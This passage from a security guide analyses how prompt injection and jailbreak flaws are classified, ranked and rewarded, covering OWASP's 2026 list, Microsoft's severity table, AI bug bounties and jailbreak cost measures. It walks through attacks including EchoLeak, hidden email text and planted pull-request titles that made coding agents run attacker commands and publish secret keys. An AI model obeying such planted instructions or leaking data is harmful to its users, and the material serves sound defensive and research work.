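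EchoLeak's CVE record has the same problem. It uses CWE-74, which covers many kinds of injection flaw, most of them unrelated to AI, so a mapping table cannot identify LLM01 from that code alone. Mappings therefore work reasonably well from a specific class to a general one, but badly in reverse. A team that expects to report under several schemes would do better to record the facts of the incident, such as how the text entered the system and what the system did next, and assign each code from those facts.

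### Would two people choose the same class?

Published evidence on this is thin, although most uses of a taxonomy depend on it. A proper study would give the same incident reports to several people, or several models, and count how often they agree. It would also have to correct for luck. Suppose two analysts sort 100 reports into "prompt injection" and "other", and each puts 80 in the first class. Even if they sorted at random they would agree on about 68, since 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If they actually agree on 84, a standard measure called Cohen's kappa gives

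(0.84 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.5

They have achieved only half of the possible agreement beyond chance, which is much less impressive than 84%.

Some incident reports lack the detail needed to classify them, which limits agreement even when definitions aren't in dispute. Respan reports that OWASP collected 7,714 incidents for its 2026 LLM list, but about one in seven lacked enough information to classify, leaving 6,639. These figures don't establish that a second team would have classified the remaining incidents the same way.

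EchoLeak is a single case and can't replace a study, but it is revealing because experts had far more detail than a typical incident report provides. Microsoft titled the CVE record "Information Disclosure" and described the flaw in it as "Ai command injection". OWASP used EchoLeak to illustrate goal hijack. These labels are compatible because the first describes the result, the second the method and the third the effect on the agent. The change from CWE-77 to CWE-74 is different, because one company classified the same flaw in two ways under the same scheme.

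Experts also differed on whether EchoLeak was new. According to Field Effect, its discoverers assigned it to a new class they called "LLM Scope Violation", for flaws that make a model leak privileged internal data without the user's intent or involvement. Willison considered it an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. He attributes such leaks to a "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out. His description is more useful to system designers, who can check for all three conditions before an attack. The discoverers' term names the boundary that failed but describes much the same combination, and researchers have an obvious interest in having found a new class.

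Using a model to classify incidents might make the results more consistent without making them more accurate. If the report on case B omits the white text in the supplier's email, every classifier, human or AI, has good reason to call the false summary a hallucination, so they would all agree on the wrong label.

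## Why does OWASP rank prompt injection first when incident records do not?

OWASP ordered earlier editions of its LLM list by practitioners' judgement alone. For the August 2026 edition, it also counted incidents. Voters put prompt injection first, but on incidents alone it would have dropped out of the top ten.

### How OWASP combined votes and incidents

According to the software security company ReversingLabs, the OWASP project collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI. It then built classifiers to sort the records, 6,639 of which had enough detail. Steve Wilson, the list's founder, told ReversingLabs that this was the first time in three years that the project had enough data to influence its decisions.

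The vote counts for 75% of the ranking and the incident data for 25%. The project leaders did not want a single noisy year of data to override the judgement of hundreds of practitioners. They consider a 25% weight enough to move an entry "by a tier" where votes and evidence differ widely.

| | 2025 place | 2026 place | Vote compared with incident record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 | First in the vote, outside the top ten in the record |
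| Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | 2 | Close agreement |
| Excessive agency | 6 | 3 | Close agreement |
| Misinformation | 9 | 7 | Near the bottom of the vote, near the top of the record |

Invicti calls the rise of excessive agency the biggest on the list, but unbounded consumption rose further, from tenth to sixth. Improper output handling fell from fifth to last. The other four entries each fell one place and kept their relative order, so their falls show only that other entries moved past them.

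Even the large moves are hard to interpret, because OWASP changed its method and the scope of several entries at the same time. Improper output handling fell in the ranking even though it now covers more than it did in 2025. Advait Patel, who created the OWASP tool DockSec, told ReversingLabs that the entry dropped because everything above it became more urgent. That may be true, but a ranking can't show whether one risk shrank or the others grew.

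Excessive agency's rise in the ranking has firmer support. NTTデータ先端技術's *なぜ今、OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026を読むべきか 第2回* (2026), a column from a Japanese IT company, notes that OWASP added little to the entry's text and concludes that a danger people had anticipated has now appeared in practice. Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, doubts that the entry belongs so high. He argues that an AI system needs a lot of freedom to find and fix its own security gaps, so restricting it could leave an organisation less secure.

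Prompt injection fell outside the top ten, so the incident ranking must have had at least eleven categories. If each incident received one label, the eleventh-place category could hold at most 603 of the 6,639 incidents, because ten others would each hold at least as many. The classifiers left 1,075 incidents unsorted. Some of these may have been injections, since an injection is easy to miss in a report that describes only the damage. If many were, prompt injection might have ranked much higher.

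### Averaging the places gives a different order

The simplest way to combine two rankings is to average each entry's places, giving the vote three times the weight. Suppose sensitive information disclosure came second on both measures. The published accounts report close agreement but not the exact places. Its average would be

0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 2.0

Prompt injection came first in the vote and at best eleventh by incidents, so the best average it could have is

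0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5

The lowest average ranks first, so disclosure would top the list. Excessive agency would also rank above prompt injection if it came third on both measures, with an average of 3.0. For prompt injection to rank first under this method, the voters' second choice would have to come ninth or lower in the incident record. If that choice was disclosure, such a low rank would contradict the reports of close agreement.

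Averaging scores could produce the published order, because scores preserve the size of a lead. Suppose each measure scores every entry out of 100, with the vote weighted at 75% and the incident record at 25%. If prompt injection gets 100 from the voters and 10 from the incident record, its weighted average is 77.5. Disclosure, with 70 on both, averages 70 and comes second. With these weights, prompt injection stays ahead as long as its lead in the vote is more than a third of its deficit in the record. Here the lead is 30 points, and a third of the 60-point deficit is 20.

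The description of misinformation as the widest gap on the list also suggests that OWASP compared scores rather than ranks. Prompt injection has a gap of at least ten places, from first to eleventh or lower, while misinformation could have a gap of at most nine if the voters ranked only ten entries. Misinformation could still have the widest gap in places if the vote included more than ten categories.

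The project leaders may also have adjusted the order afterwards. Invicti says prompt injection keeps first place mainly because OWASP believes defences suppress the incident count, which sounds like an adjustment. But ReversingLabs reports that the balance between vote and data determines every final place. If so, prompt injection came first because its lead in the vote was large enough, and the argument about defences only explains the low count. Neither account gives a formula, so outsiders would need vote totals and incident counts for each category to check the result.

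### Could strong defences explain the low count?

OWASP argues that incident counts understate the risk of prompt injection because teams work hard to prevent it, so "fewer clean exploits reach a public database", as its list is quoted in Infosecurity Magazine. OWASP calls this a "defense effect". The reasoning is sound in principle. If thefts stop after the dental surgery locks its records room, the surgery still needs the lock.

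The argument is strongest for defences that limit the damage. Dave Hayes, a vice president at the software company FusionAuth, told ReversingLabs that if a fooled agent can reach only one record instead of a whole database, "you've turned a breach into a log entry". Companies don't submit log entries to public vulnerability databases, so a company could face injections every day without adding to OWASP's count.

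But defences can explain the low count only if most exposed applications have good ones. OWASP credits "mature teams", but less experienced teams have been deploying the same technology, and their failures should still appear in the record. Invicti also describes injections hidden in images, audio and video as mostly undefended, so strong defences can't explain their absence from the databases.

Sensitive information disclosure is another difficulty for the argument, because it suggests that effort alone does not keep a class of incident out of the databases. Companies work hard to prevent data leaks too, often under legal obligations, yet disclosure ranks near the top in both the incident record and the vote.

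People within OWASP have also been pessimistic about the defences. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reported that Ariel Fogel of OWASP had called the attack an "unresolved problem" in the architecture of generative AI. Wilson told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their techniques faster than models are getting better at detecting them. Both could be right even if companies contain most of the damage, but their comments make it doubtful that a low incident count means the models themselves are resisting attacks.

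The argument, as OWASP states it, is also weak because it is difficult to disprove. A high count would have shown that the threat was serious, and OWASP takes a low count to show the same thing, on the grounds that teams are fighting the threat. OWASP therefore needs evidence other than the count.

### Other reasons for the missing injections

Vendors may not publish these flaws. A company that repairs a flaw on its own servers, as Microsoft did with EchoLeak, has less need to issue a public notice. Microsoft still obtained a CVE, but other vendors may not. Incomplete records are not unique to AI. *SQLi Disclosures and the Last Five Years (Transparent Statistics)* (Jericho, 2015) criticised a news story about a surge in SQL injection flaws because its figures came from CVE data, which is not guaranteed to cover every public disclosure. A rise or fall in such counts can reflect what the database's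 staff managed to include.

Secrecy is not a complete explanation either. Vendors have similar reasons to keep quiet about leaks and overpowered agents, yet both categories ranked high in the incident record. To explain the gap, secrecy would have to affect prompt injection more than the other two.

Databases may also record harm more reliably than the technique that caused it. When a lawyer cites an invented case, the judge's decision becomes public and anyone who looks up the citation can see the error. In case B the user sees only a false summary, so a report of it would probably be counted as misinformation. This could raise misinformation in the incident ranking and lower prompt injection, which would explain part of both large disagreements.

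The simplest explanation may be that analysts or classifiers file an injection under its result. In one of OWASP's examples, which NTTデータ先端技術 quotes, an attacker plants text in an issue tracker, feedback form or support ticket. A user's LLM reads it and, using access that the attacker lacks, copies out code repositories or databases. Someone could reasonably record that as prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure or excessive agency. If 300 incidents began with an injection and a classifier filed 200 of them as disclosure, the records would show only 100 prompt injections.

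A diagram in OWASP's document makes this kind of filing seem likely. *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽* (Eric, 2026) describes it as a set of rings, with the ways into a system on the outside, weaknesses that amplify an attack in the middle and the final impacts at the centre. The middle ring contains excessive agency, hidden context exposure, vector weaknesses and improper output handling. That leaves prompt injection, supply chain attacks and poisoning as the natural ways in, and disclosure, unbounded consumption and misinformation as the impacts.

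Between 2025 and 2026, none of those three impacts fell in the ranking and none of the three techniques rose, as we would expect if incident data favour impacts over techniques. The evidence is weak because it covers only six entries and the vote still has most of the weight.

The four explanations are compatible, but each predicts something that researchers could look for:

| Reason for the low count | What researchers should find if it matters |
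|---|---|
| Strong defences | Many blocked or harmless injections in companies' logs, and more damaging ones where defences are weak |
| Unpublished flaws | Many injection reports in vendors' private records with no matching public entry |
| Databases that favour harms | A much higher place for prompt injection in the vulnerability databases than in the AI-harm database |
| Filing by result | Planted instructions behind many incidents that OWASP counted as leaks or excessive agency |

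OWASP could start on the last two tests without new data by publishing separate rankings for each kind of database and having people reread a random sample of the leaks and assign every label that applies. The tests for defences and unpublished flaws need records that companies rarely share.

A new EU rule may help a little. Constantin (2026), in *The hardest AI security problems...*, reports that since 11 September manufacturers have had 24 hours to warn their national response team about a vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting. The rule covers products, not how customers deploy agents, so it could miss an injection that succeeded because a customer gave an assistant too much access.

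On present evidence, the most convincing of the four explanations is that incidents are filed by their result. This explains why the records contain many leaks but few prompt injections, even though prompt injection is a leading cause of leaks. It also matches Microsoft's title for EchoLeak, "Information Disclosure". Defences probably reduce the number of recorded prompt injections too, but OWASP has not shown that they account for most of the gap between its ranking and the records.

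### Why a rank is not a severity

Prompt injection ranks first when OWASP combines the practitioners' vote with a smaller contribution from incidents. Patel describes the vote as a measure of what practitioners worry about and focus on. Their worry may reflect how often attacks happen, how much damage they do or how hard they are to stop, and the rank doesn't separate these. Some of the people involved also sell security products. Constantin points out that Wilson works for the security company Exabeam. That interest does not obviously favour prompt injection over the other entries.

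Adding incident counts does not make the rank a measure of severity, because a small embarrassment and the loss of a database each count as one incident. The counts do not give a likelihood either, because that also depends on how many applications were exposed. A hundred incidents among a thousand applications is a much higher rate than a hundred among a million.

The ranking also doesn't show how far apart the entries are. Prompt injection could be far ahead of disclosure or barely ahead of it, and the list would look the same. Each rank covers a whole class of flaws, which can differ enormously in severity. According to Invicti, OWASP's eighth-ranked entry, hidden context exposure, has a severity scale that runs from informational to critical. At the top of that scale, a leak of hidden instructions or tool descriptions helps an attacker run code on the system or extract large amounts of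 data. Such a leak is more severe than a prompt injection that makes a translation app write a limerick.

The same is true of the email assistant. The invented deadline in case D, which falls under the seventh-ranked entry, could harm the user more than the false summary in case B, which falls under the first.

The list is still useful for deciding what to teach developers or which risks a new project should check first, but less so for deciding what to repair in a particular product. Eric draws a better method for that from OWASP's diagram: decide which impact would be worst for the system, then work outwards to the weaknesses that could lead to it. For the email assistant, that impact might be a private file reaching a stranger. The developer would then start with the assistant's access to files and its freedom to send mail, which come under the third entry on the list, before trying to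 filter out every hostile email.

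## How do companies rate a reported prompt injection or hijacking?

OWASP's list ranks whole classes of risk, but a company that receives a report about its own assistant has to rate a single flaw. Many of these reports come through a bug bounty, a programme that pays outside researchers for finding flaws and reporting them privately.

### From report to payment

Suppose a researcher discovers case C, in which a stranger's email makes the assistant forward a private file, and reports it to the company that makes the assistant. Staff try to reproduce the attack from the researcher's instructions and decide whether it is in scope, meaning a kind of flaw the programme accepts. If it is, they rate its severity, which helps determine how soon engineers fix it and how much the company pays the researcher, if anything.

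Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* covers the first year in which the company paid people to report flaws in its generative AI products. Google received more than 140 reports, and about one in six led a product team to reduce the problem, similar to the share for Google's bounties generally.

AI has since made it easy to write convincing reports of flaws that do not exist. Markovic (2026) reported in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* that Google stopped taking product reports in that programme after invalid AI-generated submissions overwhelmed its reviewers. Anthropic's bounty rules of May 2026 require a working demonstration of every flaw and allow the company to close theoretical reports written by AI.

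A reported flaw can also be a hallucination. When a researcher tells a chatbot to run a command, it may generate realistic output without running anything. Microsoft therefore excludes reports in which the model only made up the output of code or the text of its system prompt.

### Microsoft's severity table

Microsoft publishes a severity table for flaws in AI systems, which its security staff use as a guideline. It rates prompt injection by what the attacker can do and how much the victim has to do. The flaw is Critical if an attacker can take another user's data, or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf, with no interaction from the user. It is Important if the attack requires some interaction, such as a click.

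EchoLeak, the Copilot flaw that needed no click, matches the description of Critical, while a later Copilot attack that needed one click matches Important. According to Ars Technica's *A single click mounted a covert, multistage attack against Copilot* (2026), researchers at the security firm Varonis sent a link that made Copilot leak the user's name, location and details from their chat history, and the theft continued after the user closed the chat. The two ratings can therefore cover equally bad losses, because needing a click affects how easily an attack succeeds, not what data it can steal.

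The table labels an injection that only influences the model's output as a "Content-related issue" instead of giving it a severity rating. Microsoft assesses these issues separately under its principles for responsible AI. Getting a model to reveal its system prompt is "Not in scope", even if the prompt is confidential. Extracting text that another user typed is rated Important if the text is confidential and Low if it is not.

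Severity also affects how much a company pays for a report. In late 2024, Microsoft's Copilot bounty program paid $12,000 to $30,000 for a Critical flaw, $4,000 to $12,000 for an Important one and nothing for anything lower. The amount within each range depended on the quality of the report.

### What changed after 2023

When Microsoft introduced the table in August 2023, it used the term "command injection", which also covered instructions in images, instead of "prompt injection". Microsoft explained in *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* that inserting text into a prompt is a vulnerability only if the text substantially changes the model's behaviour. The current table uses "prompt injection" but is stricter, requiring the unintended output to have a specific security impact.

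The first version based severity on who received the manipulated response. If only the attacker saw it, the flaw was out of scope. Microsoft gave a higher severity if the response was shown directly to other users or affected decisions about them. Case B, in which a supplier's hidden text produces a false summary, would have qualified for a rating under that version, but is now a content-related issue with no severity.

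Microsoft still applies the older test to poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with a model or its training data. Poisoning is Critical if the model generates content that other users see directly. A supplier who corrupted the assistant's training so that it praised their offers would have exploited a Critical flaw, but if they produced the same sentence with white text in an email, the flaw would not be rated. The difference makes some sense because a poisoned model can mislead everyone who uses it, while an email misleads only its recipients, but a recipient who reads the false summary is harmed just as much in either case.

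Ratings for system prompt extraction have moved in the same direction. In 2023 the severity depended on how confidential the prompt was, and now extraction never counts. This fits OWASP's advice to keep secrets out of hidden context, but if a developer ignores that advice and puts a password in the prompt, this row of the table won't necessarily reflect the damage.

### What Google, OpenAI and Anthropic accept

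Google launched a separate bounty for AI products in October 2025. It pays nothing for a prompt injection on its own, but an injection can earn a reward if it leads to one of the results on Google's list. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reported that prompt injections are out of scope, while Briefly's *Google's AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* lists two among Google's examples of qualifying flaws. One makes Google Home unlock a door, and the other summarises all of someone's email and sends the summary to the attacker.

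Google's AI bug bounty sorts reported attacks into eight categories by their result. The most serious, according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*, are attacks that change a victim's account or data "with a clear security impact". SecurityWeek reported a top reward of $20,000 for these in flagship products such as Search and Gemini, and $15,000 in a second tier that includes AI Studio, a tool for developers. Reports of sensitive data theft earn up to $15,000 in both tiers and $10,000 in other products. Bonuses for originality and a good report can raise the total to $30,000. The reward depends on the product as well as the impact, although a victim who uses a minor product may suffer just as much.

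Google directs reports of jailbreaks, hallucinations and other content problems to the feedback forms inside its products. It argues that a bounty is the wrong format for such reports. The forms can record which model produced the text and in what context, which presumably helps the people who adjust the model.

OpenAI handles agent hijacking through its Safety Bug Bounty, which it opened in March 2026 alongside its existing security bounty. The safety programme covers problems that may not meet the criteria for a security vulnerability. It accepts reports of attacks in which an outsider's text makes a victim's agent leak sensitive information or do something harmful, provided that the attack works at least half the time (OpenAI, 2026). The two programmes' teams can pass reports to each other. According to Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, the maximum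 reward is $7,500, a quarter of what Google or Microsoft has offered for its most serious flaws.

OpenAI's programme also covers harm to OpenAI itself, such as one of its agents performing prohibited actions on OpenAI's website at scale. Microsoft's rows for prompt injection mention only harm to another user, so a case where a customer talks the shop's refund agent into paying out money doesn't clearly fit any of them. Microsoft does reserve the right to rate flaws that the table omits.

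Anthropic's bounty rules do not mention prompt injection. They limit the programme to flaws in infrastructure and code, and exclude jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations, which researchers can report to a separate address. A hijacking therefore qualifies only through its effect on Anthropic's systems or software. Anthropic also holds the user responsible for some behaviour. If someone lets Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, edit files without asking, and other software then runs those files, Anthropic does not consider this a vulnerability.

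The public bounties of all four companies distinguish application flaws from jailbreaks in roughly the same way. *Program Scope*, the rules of 0DIN's separate bounty for generative AI, states the distinction most simply. A flaw belongs to the application if it lets an attacker make the application read, write or execute something without authorisation, while an attack that affects only the model's output is a jailbreak. OpenAI and Anthropic do pay for some jailbreaks, but through restricted programmes.

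### Rating the four cases

| | Microsoft's table | Google's AI bounty |
|---|---|---|
| Case A, the fake bank message | No severity; content-related issue | Product feedback |
| Case B, the planted false summary | No severity; content-related issue | Probably product feedback |
| Case C, the forwarded file | Critical, or Important if the user has to click | Theft of sensitive data, up to $15,000 before bonuses |
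| Case D, the invented deadline | No severity, since nobody attacked the assistant | Product feedback |

Case C is the only one that either company would clearly treat as a security flaw, and it closely resembles Google's example of the stolen email summary. The Critical rating depends on the assumption that asking for a summary doesn't count as user interaction. EchoLeak supports that assumption, because researchers called it a zero-click attack even though Copilot read the hostile email while helping its recipient.

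Cases A, B and D are blank in the table because both companies are rating breaches of security, not because the cases are harmless. A product team that set its priorities only by these ratings would never address the invented deadline.

### One sentence, several ratings

The same injected email can be rated differently for the same model, depending on what the assistant can do and whether the user must approve it. Suppose an email tells the assistant to find the latest contract and forward it to an outside address. If the assistant can only summarise mail, the worst result is an odd summary, which is a content-related issue under Microsoft's table. If the assistant can send files but the user must click to approve each one, the flaw is Important. If it can send them without approval, the flaw is Critical.

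The severity rating of the supplier's false claim in case B can change just as much. The claim has no severity while it only appears in a summary, but when it leads to the mistaken order, the assistant spends the user's money. That is arguably a privileged action on the user's behalf, which would make it Critical if the user doesn't have to click anything.

A developer can therefore turn an unrated flaw into a Critical one by adding a tool. Reports that a company closed while its assistant could only read mail are worth reviewing again before the company lets the assistant send mail.

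CAISI's two contrasting hijackings, the harmless email and the large leak of a user's data, could both get the table's top rating, Critical. The table is only a guideline, so Microsoft's staff can use their judgement, but an outsider who sees "Critical" can't tell which of the two happened.

### When an attack works only some of the time

Ordinary software usually fails the same way every time, but an LLM may follow a planted instruction on one run and ignore it on the next. If an attack succeeds 8% of the time, a reviewer who tries it three times has about a 78% chance (0.92³) of seeing it fail every time, and may report in good faith that it doesn't work.

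tianpan.co's *The Prompt-Injection Bug Bounty*, a post on a personal blog, argues that a rule requiring success half the time would exclude most real findings of this kind. It calculates that an 8% success rate could mean 80,000 unauthorised transfers a day for an agent that makes a million tool calls. That figure is far too high for any realistic case, since it assumes that an attacker targets every call. The underlying point is sound, however, because someone who can send thousands of emails doesn't need each one to work.

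The post recommends that researchers report a success rate over at least 20 attempts, along with the model version, its settings and its tools. Even over 20 attempts, luck can affect the measured rate a good deal. An attack with a true success rate of 40% has about a one-in-four chance of succeeding in at least 10 of 20 tries, which would make it appear to meet OpenAI's threshold.

A threshold for how often an attack must work keeps reviewers from spending days on a fluke, but it also means a flaw can be rejected just because the attack succeeds too rarely. A company could instead accept less reliable attacks and give them a lower priority, since one that steals a private file one time in twelve does the same damage when it succeeds as one that works every time. OpenAI's 2024 security bounty rules allowed something similar, letting the company adjust a standard priority rating for likelihood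 or impact.

### Reports closed as expected behaviour

Researchers also complain that companies close reports by saying the model is behaving as expected. In January 2026 the engineer John Russell disclosed four problems in Copilot, including a leaked system prompt and commands that ran inside its sandbox, an isolated area meant to contain them. HackingPassion, a security blog, quotes Microsoft's reply that they "do not qualify as security vulnerabilities". For the system prompt, the reply followed Microsoft's published rule. The sandbox is arguably there to run commands in, and Russell's case would have been stronger if a command had reached another user's data.

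An earlier dispute shows how much that kind of evidence matters. Embrace The Red's *Microsoft Copilot* describes a January 2024 report about ASCII smuggling, which hides data in invisible characters. Microsoft closed the report as low severity within a day. The researcher objected that the flaw would be more serious as part of a longer attack, but got no answer. In February he demonstrated a complete attack that extracted sales data, and Microsoft opened a case three days later. The first rating was defensible for the flaw in isolation, but Microsoft left the researcher to find out what the flaw made possible.

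### One attack, three companies

The best-documented dispute involves agents that work on GitHub, a platform where programmers store and review code. In *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft*, Guan (2026) describes how he and colleagues used planted text to make agents from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft-owned GitHub reveal secret keys. They put the text where the agents had to read it, such as in the title of a proposed code change. Anthropic's agent, which reviews code for security flaws, ran the attacker's commands and published the stolen keys as a security finding.

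| | Response to the report | Payment | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Critical | $100 | Blocked one command and added warnings to the documentation |
| Google | Accepted | $1,337 | Added protective instructions to the system prompt |
| GitHub | Closed as a known issue, then reopened | $500 | Said it was exploring further restrictions |

SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports that the attacks on Anthropic's and Google's agents needed no action from the victim. The attack on GitHub's agent worked only if the victim assigned the agent a task that contained hidden instructions. Under Microsoft's table, the first two attacks would be Critical and the third Important. GitHub first replied that the issue posed no significant security risk and that its staff could not reproduce it.

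Guan got the report reopened by showing that GitHub's own software included a filter meant to keep those keys from the agent's commands. A company that has built a control to prevent a behaviour can hardly call that behaviour "expected" when the control fails. GitHub still described the flaw as a known limitation of its architecture, and paid the $500 as thanks for a thoughtful report.

Anthropic's response is harder to interpret, because it gave the flaw a top severity rating but paid only a nominal reward. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties*, the company raised its score from 9.3 to 9.4 out of 10 after confirming that the attack could also steal GitHub access tokens. It then told Guan that the tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". Under its May 2026 rules, Anthropic pays $100 for reports that lead only to a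 warning in the documentation, and treats most flaws in its GitHub automations as outside its core products. Those rules came six months after the payment, but similar ones may have applied at the time.

Anthropic's position has some merit. By default, GitHub does not give secret keys to automations that run on code proposed from an outsider's copy of a project, so many of the exposed projects must have changed a setting. Under Microsoft's general definitions, a flaw that affects only non-default configurations can drop to Moderate. But Anthropic rated this one Critical, and its fix was narrow. Guan points out that an attacker could get the same keys with a different command, and recommends allowing the agent only the tools that a review requires.

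The Next Web found that none of the three companies issued a CVE or a public advisory. Security scanners will therefore not flag old versions of the tools, and people using those versions may never learn of the problem. The missing CVEs also fit the suggestion that unpublished flaws lower OWASP's count of prompt injections. HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other companies, recorded a 540% rise in prompt injection findings in 2025, according to tianpan.co.

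## How is the severity of a jailbreak judged?

Microsoft's severity table does not rate case A, the fake bank message. The reasoning dates from 2024, when Microsoft argued that a jailbreak, as a technique, should have no "incident severity" of its own. In its view, severity depends on which restriction the jailbreak defeats and what happens next, such as whether other people see the prohibited text or the system automatically takes an action, like deciding a loan application the way the attacker wants.

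The companies that build the most capable models treat some jailbreaks as serious before anyone has used them to cause harm. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic's restricted bounty programs cover jailbreaks that get a model to help with chemical or biological weapons.

These positions conflict less than they seem to, because Microsoft was writing about incidents, while a jailbreak technique is a means of access that anyone could use.

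The severity of a jailbreak depends on everything the method can make the model do. Suppose a tester gets a model to write a rude poem that its restrictions prohibit. The poem is harmless, but if the same method also gets the model to help with a dangerous pathogen, the flaw is very dangerous. A company that rated only the poem would leave the flaw unfixed.

### Universal jailbreaks

Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* describes a universal jailbreak as a general technique that reliably gets prohibited answers whatever the prompt. In practice, developers usually mean a technique that does this for any prompt within a particular domain, such as biological weapons or hacking.

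A jailbreak's breadth matters because serious harm usually takes many steps. Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work at the UK AI Security Institute, contrasts a single toxic reply with a method that lets someone carry out a harmful process over many exchanges with the model. A person trying to grow a pathogen would have dozens of questions and would need more help whenever a step failed, so a jailbreak that worked for only one of those questions wouldn't get them far.

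A broad jailbreak can still produce poor answers, so Anthropic is most concerned about "highly effective universal jailbreaks", which extract detailed, accurate and comprehensive information for most questions in a domain.

Checking only whether a model has a universal jailbreak would not distinguish models very well, because Davies reports that his team broke every frontier model it tested, although the work had become much harder. Differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance, and Davies credits improved resistance to developers' investment in safeguards. It may be impossible to prevent every jailbreak. According to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, Apostol Vassilev of NIST published a proof in June 2026 that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every hostile prompt. If so, it is more useful to judge a jailbreak by how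 hard it is to find and what it releases.

### A rude poem and a pathogen

Besides breadth, a reviewer can ask how dangerous the jailbroken model's output is, whether it is accurate enough to use, and how much it adds to what the attacker could already do. The skill and time an attack takes also matter, as does how quickly the developer can block it.

| | A rude poem | Sustained help with a dangerous pathogen |
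|---|---|---|
| Breadth | One answer | Answers to most questions the project raises |
| Danger of the material | Someone is offended | Many people could die |
| Accuracy and usefulness | Hardly matters | Decides whether the help works |
| Gain over existing means | None, since people write rude poems unaided | Potentially large, depending on the person's training |
| Skill and time needed | Hardly matters, given the harm | Decides how many people could attempt it |
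| Speed of blocking | Can wait for the next routine update | Urgent, even if nobody has misused it yet |

Microsoft's current guidance uses some of the same considerations but doesn't assign a severity rating. Staff decide whether a content problem is in scope by looking at the depth of the answer, the availability of the information and the nature of the interaction. The category for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons requires information "not readily available publicly", so a paragraph from an encyclopedia would not qualify. Offensive language also has a category. An offensive poem and non-public information about a pathogen could therefore both be in scope, and the scheme doesn't rank one above the other. Microsoft's staff would surely rank them, but outside researchers can't see how.

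Case A lies between these extremes. A single fake bank message is little help to a fraudster who writes well, but a jailbreak that reliably produced thousands, each tailored to its victim, would save a lot of work. Microsoft's category for malicious uses covers content that significantly reduces the effort, expertise or resources a harmful activity requires.

### Does the answer help anyone?

Many tests of jailbreaks record only whether the model complied. *Stop Testing Attacks, Start Diagnosing Defenses* (2026) points out that two common benchmarks, HarmBench and JailbreakBench, measure success this way. The paper instead weights successes by severity across 3,312 test cases. Suppose two attacks each succeed 10 times in 100, but one gets vague answers and the other gets complete instructions. Both have a 10% success rate, but if a vague answer counts for a tenth of a complete one, the weighted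 rates are 1% and 10%.

The distinction matters in practice because jailbreaking a model can make its answers worse. When Anthropic tested models on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, some jailbreaking approaches cut the score from 74% to as low as 32%. Each question has four options, so guessing would score 25%. A model impaired this much may agree to help and then give mostly wrong advice. Other approaches lowered scores less, and Anthropic worries that attackers could find new ones that keep the model's abilities intact.

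0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, the grading scheme behind the company's bounty, is meant to measure substance directly. For one biological weapons agent, its grader checks how much of the expected technical content an answer contains, and accepts the jailbreak for a bounty at 70% or above. This filters out answers that comply but contain little substance. It may not filter out errors, because an answer can cover the right topics and get them wrong, and nobody can check by trying the procedure.

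### Hours, attempts and dollars

Developers have used bounties to measure how much effort a universal jailbreak takes. In February 2025 Anthropic invited researchers to attack a demonstration version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected by classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen requests and answers. The week-long challenge had eight levels, and at each one researchers had to get the model to answer a question on a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) topic, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. HackerOne reports that 339 researchers took part in more than 300,000 chats, an average of about 900 per researcher. Four teams shared $55,000 for universal, near-universal or multiple jailbreaks.

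That is a lot of failed attempts, but somebody succeeded in only a week. The total is also a poor measure of how long a skilled team needs, because it includes everyone who tried and gave up.

FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers, measures the effort in money. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak a model reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The July results for four leading models differed more than a hundredfold. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000, but it did jailbreak Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

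The $14,000 is a minimum for the attacks FAR.AI tried, and other people may know better ones. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and FAR.AI's head, Gleave (2026), mention a universal jailbreak that did get GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. A cost of $14,000 would also deter a curious teenager but probably not a criminal gang.

For newer models, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the chance that a single attempt breaks the safeguards against helping with chemical weapons. In November 2026, it was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 71 tries on average for the first model and 18 for the second. A script can easily make 71 attempts, so the lower rate is reassuring only if the provider notices and bans the account before one succeeds.

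Counting jailbreaks is less informative than assessing how broadly they work and what they release. Hall (2026), *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports that 0DIN had 130 working jailbreaks for Claude Opus 4.7, 91 for Opus 4.8 and 11 for Fable 5. All 11 were known before Fable 5 launched, and 11 is a minimum because Anthropic suspended access before 0DIN finished testing. The fall suggests real progress, but a single universal jailbreak would be worse than all 11 if those 11 released nothing important.

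### A scale from CJS-0 to CJS-4

In July 2026 Anthropic published a draft scale for jailbreaks that release help with hacking, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS). Its levels are:

- CJS-0: None, or Informational
- CJS-1: Low
- CJS-2: Medium
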